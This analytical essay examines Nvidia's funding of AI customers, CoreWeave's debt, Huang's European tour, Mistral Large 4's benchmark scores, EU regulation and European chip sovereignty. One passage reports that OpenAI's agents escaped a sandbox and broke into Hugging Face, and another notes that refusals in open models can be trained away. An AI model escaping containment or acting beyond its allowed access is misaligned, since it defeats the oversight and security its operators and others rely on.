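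*Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia was considering the guarantee for a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio, along with $350 billion of financing for chips. Nvidia's shares fell about 5% on 27 July, and the cost of insuring its debt rose sharply. By late August, Nvidia had reduced the guarantee to less than $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026). Nvidia's August filing gives the final limit as $105 billion.

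Nvidia seems to have reduced its guarantee mainly by covering a smaller part of the site. The July plan worked out at $25 billion per gigawatt for 10 gigawatts, while the signed guarantee works out at about $24.7 billion per gigawatt for 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia also has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts. At the same rate, that would add about $94 billion and bring the total close to $200 billion.

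The guarantee covers the "land, power and shell" of the campus, meaning the site, its electricity and the buildings without the computers. The developer, SB Energy, will lease these to OpenAI for 20 years. A lender would hesitate to finance buildings for a tenant without a strong credit rating, so Nvidia has agreed to cover specified parts of the rent and power payments if OpenAI defaults. The guarantee takes effect in stages as SB Energy completes the buildings. The first stage is due in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, which begins in early 2028. Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent, and the guarantee ends early if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating.

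In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. This ties funding to sales much more openly than any terms Nvidia has published for its European stakes.

It could still be a good deal for Nvidia. If each gigawatt held $30 billion of Nvidia equipment, the first 4.25 gigawatts would bring in nearly $130 billion of sales. If OpenAI had a 10% chance of defaulting when half of the guarantee was still in force, the expected cost would be about $5 billion. Those figures are guesses, and the expected cost doesn't show the main danger, which is that OpenAI would be most likely to default in a general AI slump, when Nvidia's other customers would also be in trouble and there would be little demand for an empty data centre in Ohio.

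### CoreWeave's fall during the tour

Investors were already worrying about such a slump while Huang was in Europe. On 14 October, the day news of his British donation came out, shares in CoreWeave, the largest neocloud and one in which Nvidia holds shares, fell more than 15%. The next morning they were down another 6% before the market opened, and the yield on one of CoreWeave's bonds had passed 16%, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). The bond's price had fallen so far that a buyer would earn 16% a year if CoreWeave paid everything it owed, which usually means investors have serious doubts about being repaid.

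Insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about 10% of the insured sum each year. Reuters translated this into a nearly 63% chance of default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier. The calculation depends on what lenders would recover. If they got half their money back, insurers would need a default rate of 20% a year to break even, and over five years

$1 - e^{-0.2 \times 5} = 1 - e^{-1} \approx 63\%.$

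If lenders recovered only 40%, the same insurance price would imply a default probability of about 57%. Insurers also charge extra for taking the risk, so their own estimate is probably lower, but still very high for a company that owes about $50 billion.

CoreWeave planned to spend between $35 billion and $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue, so it can't keep growing without borrowing. At 16%, another $20 billion of debt would cost $3.2 billion a year in interest, about a quarter of that revenue. Its GPUs also lose value as Nvidia releases better ones. If lenders become unwilling to lend more, neoclouds will order fewer chips even if their own customers still want more computing. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, describe CoreWeave as something of an early warning sign for AI investments generally.

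The borrowing goes well beyond CoreWeave. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that Nvidia and six other large technology companies had more than $3 trillion of obligations not recorded as debt on their balance sheets. These included over $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and over $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts that require payment even if the buyer doesn't use the service. The Fed warned against comparing these sums directly with debt, partly because many payments are years away.

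Many of the first losses in a slump would fall on investors outside the technology industry. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier data-centre debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers and related borrowers. In a Fed survey of 23 contacts at banks, funds and other financial firms in September and October, 87% named AI as a significant risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May.

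### Nvidia's reply and the case that demand is real

Nvidia responds that customers want more chips than it can make. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), on 26 August, the company said that every cloud it serves was fully using its chips. Customers' forecasts pointed to growth doubling the following year, but Nvidia expected about 70% because supply was limited. It raised its forecast in November, after CoreWeave's fall and Huang's resignation.

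In its August filing, Nvidia argued that neoclouds and AI developers have plenty of demand but lack the credit ratings to finance large data centres. On this view, Nvidia is filling a gap in the loan market by backing companies that can easily afford the payments.

Full use of the chips is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an AI developer that spends its investors' money on training will keep its GPUs just as busy as one that pays from its own sales. It matters more whether customers that Nvidia isn't funding pay for AI, and many clearly do. Anthropic told investors that its quarterly revenue had reached $16.8 billion, according to the newsletter in which Nolan described the London event. That is a large sum from such customers, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic can pay for everything it has ordered.

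Nvidia's accounts also give a rough limit on how much its share purchases could have contributed to revenue. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in the six months to late July and had revenue of $177.8 billion. If all of that money had come back within those six months, it would have supplied 24% of the revenue. If a quarter had come back, as in the first worked example, the figure would be 6%. Neoclouds that also borrow could push the percentage higher. But about half of the July quarter's revenue came from hyperscalers, which have large profits from other businesses. Some of the computing they rent out, though, goes to AI developers that Nvidia has funded.

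The case for real demand is therefore fairly strong for Nvidia's sales as a whole, and weaker for the most indebted customers. With its August results, Nvidia announced plans with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and four other financial firms to raise over $500 billion from other investors for AI infrastructure. If those investors put up the money after examining the customers carefully, that would be good evidence of demand, but it would show only that they trust Nvidia if they did it mainly because Nvidia had agreed to cover their losses.

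### What the European money could change

The European investments are too small to raise Nvidia's sales by much. If a quarter of the new $2 billion returned as revenue, Nvidia would receive $500 million, probably over several years. That is about 0.4% of its current quarterly sales. A quarter of the whole "nearly $10 billion" would be about $2.5 billion, or roughly 0.5% of annual sales. The neoclouds in that total could return more because they borrow, but even $4.5 billion from Nscale would be about 1% of annual sales.

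Basu links the tour to investors' doubts about neoclouds and suggests that new customers in Europe could support demand for chips if the neoclouds run into trouble. Large national data centres could provide that support in the long run, but the October stakes are too small to.

A few million dollars from Nvidia could let a startup such as Hiverge hire a whole research team, and a neocloud with Nvidia as a shareholder can more easily persuade banks to lend. But such a company also has more to lose if Nvidia stops investing. After Huang resigned, venture investors and founders expected Nvidia to make fewer deals, according to a report in The Information that Dina cites. Deals at Nscale and another neocloud, Firmus, depended on Nvidia continuing to invest at the same pace. Nscale told American regulators in a prospectus filed the day Huang left that it would need more capital to fund its business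 and grow.

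## The case for Europe joining the AI race

Huang also argued that Europe should want this much AI because it had fallen behind and could still catch up. "Europe needs to get in the race," he said in Paris. Over the next eight days he described at least three races: to build the strongest models, to own the data centres, and to use AI in industry.

In Paris, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang talked mostly about models, offering open ones as the way to close the gap with the United States. He uses "AI factories" to mean data centres. On stage with Chancellor Merz in Berlin, he talked about industry, saying "The next wave of AI is physical" and listing robotics, manufacturing, cars and heavy industry, according to ABC News' *Nvidia CEO urges German manufacturers to adopt AI* (2026).

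Europe could lose the race to build the strongest model, which only one company can win, and still do well at using AI, since a German pump maker and a Korean one can both use it. Huang tended to switch between these meanings of the race. 凤凰网 reported that in London, the week before he met Merz, he said nothing pained him more than seeing a country that once led in technology fall so far behind. Germany lags most in models and data centres, but the remedy he proposed in Berlin was more AI in factories.

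His argument has five premises:

1. Europe is behind in AI.
2. Being behind is costly, and Europe may not get another chance.
3. Open-weight models make catching up affordable.
4. Europe's strength in machinery gives it an opening in robotics.
5. Early regulation would hold the industry back.

### How far behind Europe is

Europe is clearly behind in data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power of the AI supercomputers it could identify and China about 15%, leaving roughly 10% for Europe and everyone else. The estimate is old and missed many private machines, but only a very large error would change the conclusion that Europe is behind.

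The funding gap is similar. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024 and $4.5 billion into British ones, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Mistral's €3 billion round is about a ninth of what Nvidia alone committed to OpenAI in February 2026.

The case is much weaker for the use of AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. That share is low but rising quickly. American surveys use a different question, so it is hard to tell whether Europe or the US is ahead.

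In June 2025 Huang forecast that Europe's AI computing capacity would grow tenfold within two years. At a steady pace, it should have grown by a factor of

$10^{16/24} \approx 4.6$

in the 16 months to October 2026. Nvidia does not appear to have published a starting figure or a running count, so outsiders can't check. Some of the hardware has certainly arrived. Sferical One is running in Sweden, and Mistral has trained a large model in its own European data centres. But Mistral used about 4,000 GPUs for that, while its June 2025 plan was for 18,000 Grace Blackwell systems. It may be using others to serve customers.

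Even if Europe's computing power grows tenfold in two years, as Huang forecasts, Europe may not catch up. That rate means doubling about every seven months, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of growth worldwide, so Europe's share of the total would stay about the same.

Expensive electricity, which people often blame for the lag, adds fairly little to the cost of AI. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, found in his 2024 report on competitiveness that European companies paid two to three times as much for power as American ones. But running a GPU for an hour takes about 20 cents of power at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and 50 cents at 25 cents, a difference of less than 8% of a $4 hourly rental price.

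ABC News reports that permits and bureaucracy delay German projects for years. If GPU rental prices fall by 20% a year, a GPU that sits unused for two years, awaiting a building and a grid connection, will earn 36% less per hour than it would have at the start.

### The cost of being late

"This industrial revolution is so mighty, so powerful. You don't have another chance," Huang told the Berlin audience. According to a Chinese transcript of the talk, 观察者网's *“世界科先声”编译* (2026), he added that people should always assume there won't be another chance, whether or not there would be. This qualification, which the ABC News report leaves out, makes the line more a rule for planning than a prediction.

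The industrial history Huang described that evening also gives latecomers some hope. He said electrification created three great industrial centres: Germany, the United States and Japan. Over the past 50 years, America moved much of its manufacturing to China, so the three are now Germany, Japan and China. On this account, China joined the leaders after missing the first revolution, and Germany stayed among them without leading the second. Huang even argued that AI resets the competition, because computers can now program themselves and America's lead in software counts for less.

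Waiting can also save money. GPU rental prices, for example, fell steeply after 2023. A company that waited would have missed two years of practice but bought better models for less.

Huang had a better argument for moving quickly, but it got less attention. Germany's workforce is ageing, and skilled workers take their knowledge of how to make things with them when they retire. He wants them to teach it to AI systems before they leave. A company that waits until 2030 may get cheaper and better GPUs, but more of these workers will have retired by then.

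The leaders could also become impossible to catch if AI speeds up AI research, because the best models would then help build the next ones. This is a serious reason to worry about falling behind in models, but a much weaker reason to rush to build a pump factory.

AI would not fix everything that holds Europe back. In Xinhua's *German business leader urges pragmatic approach to China-EU economic ties* (2026), Michael Schumann, who chairs a German foreign-trade association, blames underinvestment in infrastructure, bureaucracy, and high energy and labour costs. AI might help with labour costs, but it can't substitute for new railway lines or cheap Russian gas.

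### Mistral Large 4 as a test of open models

Mistral's release of Large 4 that same month was a good test of the open-model premise. The company launched a preview on 6 October as a challenge to China's lead in open models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*). On 29 October, after three more weeks of training, it released the weights for anyone to download.

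Mistral's Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). ("Le Chonk", internet slang for a fat cat, is Mistral's nickname for the model.) Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that Mistral divided much of it into 128 specialised parts, and the model uses only a few of them for each word or piece of a word. It therefore uses about 49 billion parameters at a time, under 5% of the total. This saves a lot of computing, though the whole model still has to fit in memory.

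Maier gives the number of training GPUs as 3,800, which most reports round to 4,000. Mistral has not said what the training cost. If it rented 4,000 GPUs at $4 an hour for 100 days, the bill would be

$4{,}000 \times 24 \times 100 \times 4 \approx 38$ million dollars.

Salaries, data and failed experiments would add a lot to the cost of a training run. Still, a company that has just raised €3 billion can afford several runs, so Huang is right that a European developer can pay to build a large open model.

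It may not have caught up, however. On 27 October, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, office work, coding and science. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) adds several scores. The score for Large 4 is for the preview and comes from *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026) by Le Fil IA, an automated French news service.

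| Model | Developer | Weights in late October 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI (US) | Closed | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google (US) | Closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | Promised by 4 November | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | Released | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | Released | 32 |
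| Mistral Large 4 preview | Mistral (France) | Released on 29 October, after more training | 25 |

The extra training must have helped, since Large 4 rose from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. But that test makes up only a tenth of the index, so the gain adds about 1.3 points. Even if Large 4 had gained 13 points on every test, it would reach 38, still 20 points behind Opus 5.5.

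Large 4 looked closer to the leading models three weeks earlier. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the preview scored 38 on the previous version of the index, the best result for any model from outside the United States and China. Artificial Analysis then changed the tests so that 60% of the index relies on private questions or hidden answers. Le Fil IA reports that a dozen open models lost 12 to 16 points while Opus 5.5 held steady.

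Open models may have done well on the old tests partly because their developers had trained them on published questions, whether accidentally or deliberately. The new index also includes more long, practical tasks, at which closed models may be better. Either way, the open models trailed the leaders by more on the new tests than on the old ones.

Mistral describes the final version as the best open-weight model for coding, and some of its evidence is good. In blind comparisons, graders preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's 64% of the time and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 56% of the time. They preferred it to Claude Opus 5.5's only 22% of the time.

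Another part of the claim is less well supported. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a model can change real software well enough that its maintainers would accept the change. Mistral ranks Large 4 first among open models on this test, with 19.7% against 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But 杨 reports 28% for a newer version of the DeepSeek model, whose weights were already public. Mistral appears to have compared its model with the older version. On a test of finding and fixing security flaws, Mistral's own chart shows Large 4 at 51%, behind DeepSeek at 57% and MiMo, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, at 56%.

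Large 4 is therefore roughly level with released Chinese models at coding, behind them overall on the preview's score, and far behind the best closed models. This is impressive for a company with a fraction of its American rivals' money, but it does not close the gap Huang was talking about in Paris.

Open models do far more for companies that only want to use AI. A manufacturer can download Large 4 and run it on its own machines. This appeals to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI, and Mistral is courting them, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. At one byte per parameter, the model fits on four of Nvidia's newest GPUs. Renting those all year at $4 an hour each costs about $140,000, a large expense for a small workshop but an ordinary one for a factory with 500 staff. Companies that use the model less can instead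 pay Mistral $0.70 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $2.10 per million output tokens.

A European factory doesn't need a European model for this, because it can download DeepSeek's. Its competitors in Ohio and Shenzhen can do the same, so open models keep Europe from being locked out but give it no advantage. Dina points out that users of open models still have to pay Nvidia for the hardware.

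### Machinery and robots

Huang sees Europe's knowledge of machines as its advantage. "Electrons will never replace atoms," he told Merz's audience. According to trend.at, he said in his Berlin keynote that no other region had committed itself so fully to high-quality mechatronics, electronics and mechanical systems, and that the resulting skills and data were an excellent basis for physical AI.

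Merz was delighted and called the data inside German companies a secret weapon. He urged the owners of the Mittelstand, Germany's small and medium-sized firms, to open their companies to AI. Draghi has also named manufacturing data as an area where Europe could compete. Industry already has some AI products. The head of Mercedes-Benz had just promised Merz that the new S-Class would drive itself in Germany by the end of the year, and Agile Robots had built its humanoid robot with Nvidia.

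Good machines may matter more in robotics than in chatbots. A company can distribute a language model worldwide in a day, but robots need gearboxes that last for millions of movements, a supply of spare parts, and technicians who can repair them at any hour. German companies have decades of experience providing these.

But China can provide them too. In Berlin, Huang described China as possibly the only country with great strength in both manufacturing and computer science. According to the International Federation of Robotics, China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of the world's total, while Germany installed about 27,000. Those are mostly conventional robots, but factories that already use many robots are good places to collect data and try out new ones.

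The data may also be less useful than Merz hopes. Temperature and vibration records from a milling machine can help predict when a part will break, but training a robot hand to pick up a screw requires recordings of movements and their results. The useful data that does exist is spread across thousands of firms in different formats, and many of them regard it as a trade secret. If they won't share it, each firm will have only a small amount to train on.

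Huang said general AI could never replace specialist expertise, but he also said workers should turn their expertise into programs and teach it to AI. These statements are in tension, because once a company has done that, someone can copy the result. Huang recognised the danger and told Germany to import the technology but keep its knowledge at home. A firm that follows this advice needs control over where its models run, which is a practical argument for open weights.

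The robotics premise is plausible, and I think more so than the claim about models, but it supports only the modest conclusion that Europe has a reason to adopt AI in its existing industries. Europe also faces competition in robotics.

### The exchange with Merz on regulation

Near the end of the conversation, Merz told Huang that Brussels was debating AI rules intensely, and asked how Europe could regulate AI better than others. He said it would be wrong to have no rules or overly strict ones, and that Europe also had to consider the harm AI had already done and might still do.

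Huang said that safety was essential and that an industry without safe products had no future. He said companies must first invent the technology that makes AI safe, then follow good practices when they use it, with industry and government rules on top of that. He wanted governments to regulate particular applications, as they do with products that use the internet, rather than the underlying technology.

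"There's nothing to regulate if the industry doesn't thrive," he said, in Basu's English version. He added that Germany should want its AI industry to be both successful and safe. Merz replied by calling for common rules, at least across Europe and preferably worldwide. Huang cut in, "Give Germany a chance. Give this industry a chance."

凤凰网's headline, in which Huang asks why Europe talks of regulation when it lacks the technology, made the exchange sound harsher than it was. In 观察者网's transcript, Huang does say there was nothing to regulate if the technology didn't exist, but he was explaining that companies had to invent *safety* technology first, as Nvidia and Mercedes had to for self-driving cars. His actual complaint about regulation came later, in his line about a thriving industry.

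That complaint has some merit. A large company can hire a legal department to deal with a new law, while a startup with ten employees may have to put its best engineer on paperwork for months. Uncertainty about the rules also costs money. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

But Europe's main AI law, the AI Act, is closer to Huang's advice than his remarks suggest. Most of it regulates applications, banning a few, such as social scoring, and setting strict rules for high-risk ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of them until December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery until August 2028.

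The Act also regulates the underlying technology, an approach Huang opposes. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them and have a copyright policy. If training a model takes more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, its developer must normally also test it for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

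Large 4 probably falls under the stricter rules. If each of Mistral's 4,000 GPUs did $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, which is realistic for this generation, they would pass the threshold in

$10^{25} / (4{,}000 \times 10^{15}) = 2.5 \times 10^{6}$ seconds,

or about 29 days. Mistral trained the model in Europe and released it there anyway. Nobody can count the models that other Europeans gave up on, but the Act evidently did not stop the most ambitious one. Lack of money and computing power explains Europe's lag in models better than a law whose first rules took effect in February 2025, when the American companies were already far ahead.

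Huang's favourite example, self-driving cars, also does little to support his argument, because carmakers develop them under some of the strictest product rules in the world. In 2021, Mercedes won approval in Germany for a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in some traffic jams. It could sell the system because Germany already had rules that allowed it.

### The argument against racing

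Some people object to the race itself. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. Dina noted that European calls to slow down were growing as Huang arrived in Paris. Pope Leo XIV had also criticised the industry over AI safety, and Huang replied that they all cared about the same thing.

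The argument is about incentives. A developer that spends six more months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to cut its testing short, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. As a rough illustration, suppose each of five developers has a 2% chance a year of causing a disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is

$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%.$

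A sixth developer raises the total risk to 11.4%. If competition also makes all six more careless, and each one's risk rises from 2% to 3%, the total rises to 16.7%. The percentages are invented, but they show why people who fear a race worry more about the pressure it creates than about one more company joining.

Open weights also create a security risk, because people who download them can try to train away a model's refusals. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses about 97% of harmful cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has warned of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from open models. His company sells a closed competitor, so the claim should be checked, though not dismissed.

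Huang answered such worries in London. Nolan (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity* that he said, "I'm willing to accept no incidents of cybersecurity." Altman had recently said that the world might have to accept "some bad things happening", including major hacks, in return for much greater benefits. Huang said all the incidents so far were avoidable. He recalled that clicking on a website could infect a PC in the early days of the consumer internet, until browsers began to run each site in isolation. He wants developers to isolate AI agents in secure containers in the same way.

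This is sensible engineering, and researchers could test it with the computing time Nvidia promised in Britain. But in July, OpenAI's agents had already escaped from a sandbox, a container of this kind, and broken into Hugging Face, which Nvidia later agreed to buy. Huang can reply that the container was too weak, but he could say that after every escape, so the reply can't show that a strong enough container exists.

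An agent also has to act outside its container to be useful, for instance by sending email or changing a company's code. "No incidents" is a very high standard at that scale. If agents carried out 100 million tasks a day and caused a breach in one in every 10 million, there would still be ten breaches a day.

Huang told Fortune that AI was "completely in our control" and that people who think it could end civilisation "really ought to stop working on it". This is a fair challenge to anyone who warns of catastrophe while building the technology. They usually answer that if one careful company stops, less careful ones will carry on. That is a reason to slow everyone down together, which Huang also rejects.

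Huang's position had hardened since August, when he said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control; by mid-September he was telling CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He also suggested that AI leaders who called for a slowdown had ulterior motives (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

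Nvidia would lose sales in a slowdown, so the point about motives applies to Huang at least as much. He is also far more confident than the evidence allows when he puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at zero, though he could reasonably argue that it is very low. Engineers don't put the chance of failure at zero even for bridges, which they understand much better than AI, and a 1% risk of extinction would justify a great deal of caution.

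The best reply to the safety case against joining is that Europe is too far behind to make the race more dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI are probably not cutting their testing short because of Mistral. But this reply is awkward for Huang, because it would no longer hold if Europe caught up.

Using AI in industry avoids most of this problem. A factory that installs a robot or runs an existing open model puts little pressure on anyone to train a more dangerous model. Europe could adopt AI this way and still support a slowdown at the frontier, which would also give its own developers time to catch up. Merz's wish for worldwide rules fits this combination quite well, and Huang did not address that wish when he pleaded for the industry to be given a chance.

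## Whether buying from Nvidia can make Europe independent

Huang presented Nvidia's technology as a way for European countries to control their own AI. According to a June 2025 Reuters story on CTV News, he has promoted sovereign AI since 2023, arguing that every region has its own language, knowledge, history and culture and that every nation should own its AI. But Nvidia is an American company, so a country that buys its chips to depend less on American technology only partly succeeds.

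Nolan reports that Huang responded to this concern in London by arguing that sovereignty depends on who controls the data, the service and the ability to advance the technology, not just on where the chips come from. Huang said Nvidia could supply its whole platform to a local company to run, and that being able to run the service locally mattered most.

Nolan and Basu both warn that Europe could end up depending on a single American chipmaker instead of American clouds. Lionel Laurent, a Bloomberg columnist, made a fuller version of this argument in June 2025, in a column republished by Advisor Perspectives. He called Nvidia's offer "sovereignty-as-a-service" and wrote that the company had 80% of the market and would strengthen its position each time customers replaced their chips.

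Laurent also described a panel that compared sovereign AI to a national airline, arguing that passengers care about the flag and who runs the flights, not who built the plane. Laurent replied that airlines may be relaxed about who builds their planes because Airbus exists, so an airline that falls out with Boeing can order from another manufacturer.

Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital said that Europe should pay for "good enough" alternatives to Nvidia's chips or risk digital colonialism. Three months later, Air Street was among the firms that joined Nvidia's £2 billion pledge to British startups. Benaich evidently objected to Europe having no other supplier, not to working with Nvidia.

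### Who controls each layer

An AI service has several layers, and a European buyer usually controls some of them but not others.

| Layer | Who usually controls it in a European project built on Nvidia equipment | What the buyer keeps if Nvidia stops supplying it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia designs them and TSMC makes them in Taiwan | The chips already installed, until they fail |
| Chip software | Nvidia | Installed versions, without new fixes |
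| Data centre | A European owner or landlord | The building, power and cooling |
| Operator | A European telecoms or cloud company | Its staff and control over access |
| Model | The customer if the weights are open, otherwise the developer | Any weights it has downloaded |
| Data | The customer | Everything it has stored |
| Governing law | The EU and the host country for the service, the US for chip exports | European legal protection, but no right to American exports |

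Huang is right that the operator matters a lot. The operator can read logs, suspend a customer or hand over files. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities demand data from companies under their jurisdiction, even data stored in Europe. A chip supplier normally has no customer files to hand over.

Buying from Nvidia only partly meets Huang's third condition, the ability to advance the technology. A European company can train new models on Nvidia's GPUs and build products with them, but it can't design the next GPU or freely change Nvidia's closed software. By Huang's definition, then, these purchases give Europe most of what it needs for sovereignty but leave out an important part.

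### What would happen if supplies stopped

Suppose an operator has 10,000 GPUs and can't buy any more. If 5% of those still working fail each year, after five years it will have

$10{,}000 \times 0.95^5 \approx 7{,}700.$

That is enough to keep most services going. But if computing capacity elsewhere grows tenfold in two years, the operator's share of the world total will fall by about 91%, almost entirely because others have grown. This would be disastrous for a company trying to build the best model, but it might not affect a factory that uses an existing model to spot bad welds.

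Losing software updates would be less visible at first. Installed software should keep working, and Nvidia said in August 2025 that its GPUs had no kill switches or backdoors. But the operator would get no fixes for newly discovered security flaws, which is dangerous for a cloud with hundreds of outside customers. It might also lose the right to use programs that Nvidia sells by subscription. Open-source software could replace some of them after months of work.

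The most serious case is an American export ban, because it could stop new chips, repairs and updates at the same time. It would probably cover Nvidia's American competitors too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to some EU members, including Poland and Portugal, while giving France and Germany nearly free access. The Trump administration dropped it that May, two days before most of it was due to apply.

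An American cloud company could cut off a European customer within hours, because it runs the machines. Nvidia or the US government could stop deliveries just as quickly, but the GPUs already in Europe would keep working for years. Moving from an American cloud to a European one with Nvidia chips therefore makes Europe much safer in a sudden crisis. How much it helps over ten years depends on whether Europe can find or build a replacement for Nvidia's chips while the existing ones still work.

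### Deutsche Telekom's cloud in Munich

The industrial cloud that Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom planned in 2025 opened in Munich in February 2026, with nearly 10,000 GPUs. Friedrich Merz had called the plan an "important step" for Germany's digital sovereignty.

In *For a sovereign Germany*, Telekom's own account of the project, Schindera writes that Telekom provides the physical infrastructure, the German software company SAP provides the platform on which customers build applications, and Nvidia provides the GPUs and much of the software that runs on them. The data-centre company Polarise helped build the site, according to TelecomTV's *DT opens the doors to its AI factory*.

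The data stays in Germany, where EU privacy and cybersecurity rules and German data-protection law apply, according to MyBusinessFuture's *Telekom and NVIDIA Launch Europe’s First Sovereign Industrial AI Cloud in Munich*. The model can also be European. RCR Wireless' *Deutsche Telekom launches industrial AI factory in Munich* describes Soofi, a project to build an open-source, 100-billion-parameter model that developers would train and run entirely in Europe. Training was under way in Munich by November 2026.

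The service fits Huang's definition well because a German company runs it and customers can keep their data and choose their models. T-Systems, Telekom's business-services arm, promises in an advertisement printed as medianet's *Souveräne KI für Europa’s Unternehmen* (2026) that companies can use the cloud without becoming dependent on American hyperscalers, which is true only because Nvidia, though American, isn't a hyperscaler.

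Telekom also relies on Nvidia for software. In October, vCluster Labs announced in *vCluster Automates Private AI Cloud Services on Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud* (2026) that it had helped Telekom deploy DSX OS, Nvidia's software for running AI data centres, on that cloud. To switch to another chipmaker, Telekom would now have to replace that software too.

Its customers would also need persuading. Bernhard reported in *Ausverkauft* on 11 November that the site was sold out. Ferri Abolhassan, who runs T-Systems, said customers mainly wanted Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while the other class of card on site was harder to sell and took more explaining. Telekom is therefore spending just under €250 million to double the number of high-performance chips and add Nvidia's newer B300 systems. It is already planning a third stage, which it couldn't build as planned if Nvidia stopped delivering.

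It is unclear how many GPUs Deutsche Telekom is adding. IT-Times' *Deutsche Telekom verdoppelt Kapazitäten in Münchner KI-Fabrik auf 20.000 Nvidia-GPUs* (2026) gives a new total of 20,000, but Bernhard writes that Telekom didn't disclose the number added. Another 10,000 GPUs for €250 million would cost €25,000 each, far below the roughly $90,000 per GPU for the whole system at Sferical One in Sweden. Telekom may be doubling only part of its stock, or paying for some of the equipment separately.

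Even a German operator could come under some American pressure. Telekom owns more than half of T-Mobile US, so Washington could threaten a business that matters far more to Telekom than the Munich cloud does.

The EU has a similar problem with its planned "gigafactories", very large AI data centres meant to reduce Europe's reliance on American companies. An EU official told Reuters in 2025 that Huang had promised to set aside some of Nvidia's chip production for them. Telekom may build one in Bavaria, but its chief executive, Tim Höttges, complained that the EU's terms would require operators to reserve 60% of capacity for the public sector. He expected paid use of at most 10 to 15% under the tender, and said his investors couldn't finance that.

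### Bull's factory in Angers

France has tried to gain control of another part of the supply chain by buying Bull, which makes supercomputers. The state completed the purchase from the IT group Atos on 31 March 2026, at a valuation of up to €404 million. Bull's plant in Angers is the only one in Europe dedicated to building these machines, according to *French supercomputer maker Bull doubles output to boost Europe's AI ambitions* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), a Reuters story.

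Bull's chief executive, Emmanuel Le Roux, supported the case for such a company with an example from the 1980s, when the United States stopped shipping supercomputers to France's nuclear agency and France turned to Bull for the machines it used to simulate nuclear tests. That embargo is the best precedent for the export ban critics fear, and France got round it because it had a company with the right skills.

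Bull reopened the expanded factory in early October 2026. Speakers at the inauguration called it an investment in French and European technological sovereignty, according to *Supercalcul et IA : Bull change d’échelle à Angers* (2026), published by ALDEV, the local development agency. The €80 million expansion doubled output from six to 12 racks a month, and Bull could reach 24 in 2027. If every rack were one of Nvidia's 72-GPU systems, 12 a month would be about 10,400 GPUs a year, roughly as many as the Munich cloud has.

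Bull is preparing to make those systems with Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. Bull and Foxconn's *Bull et Foxconn renforcent l'infrastructure européenne d'IA* (2026) sets out how they will build Vera Rubin NVL72, the generation after Blackwell. Foxconn will make and test the systems in the Czech Republic, and Bull will assemble and check them in Angers and add its own AI software. Ives reports that Bull also plans to build the next version, Vera Rubin Ultra, in 2028.

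The companies describe this as "made in Europe", which is fair for the assembly and some of the software, but the GPUs still come from Nvidia. Damien Lucas, who runs the French cloud company Scaleway, was more careful in the same announcement, calling the servers a "more European" alternative. He said Scaleway wanted protection from foreign laws that reach into Europe, and fewer technological dependencies. A server from Angers helps somewhat with the dependencies but does little about exposure to foreign laws, which depends mostly on who operates the server.

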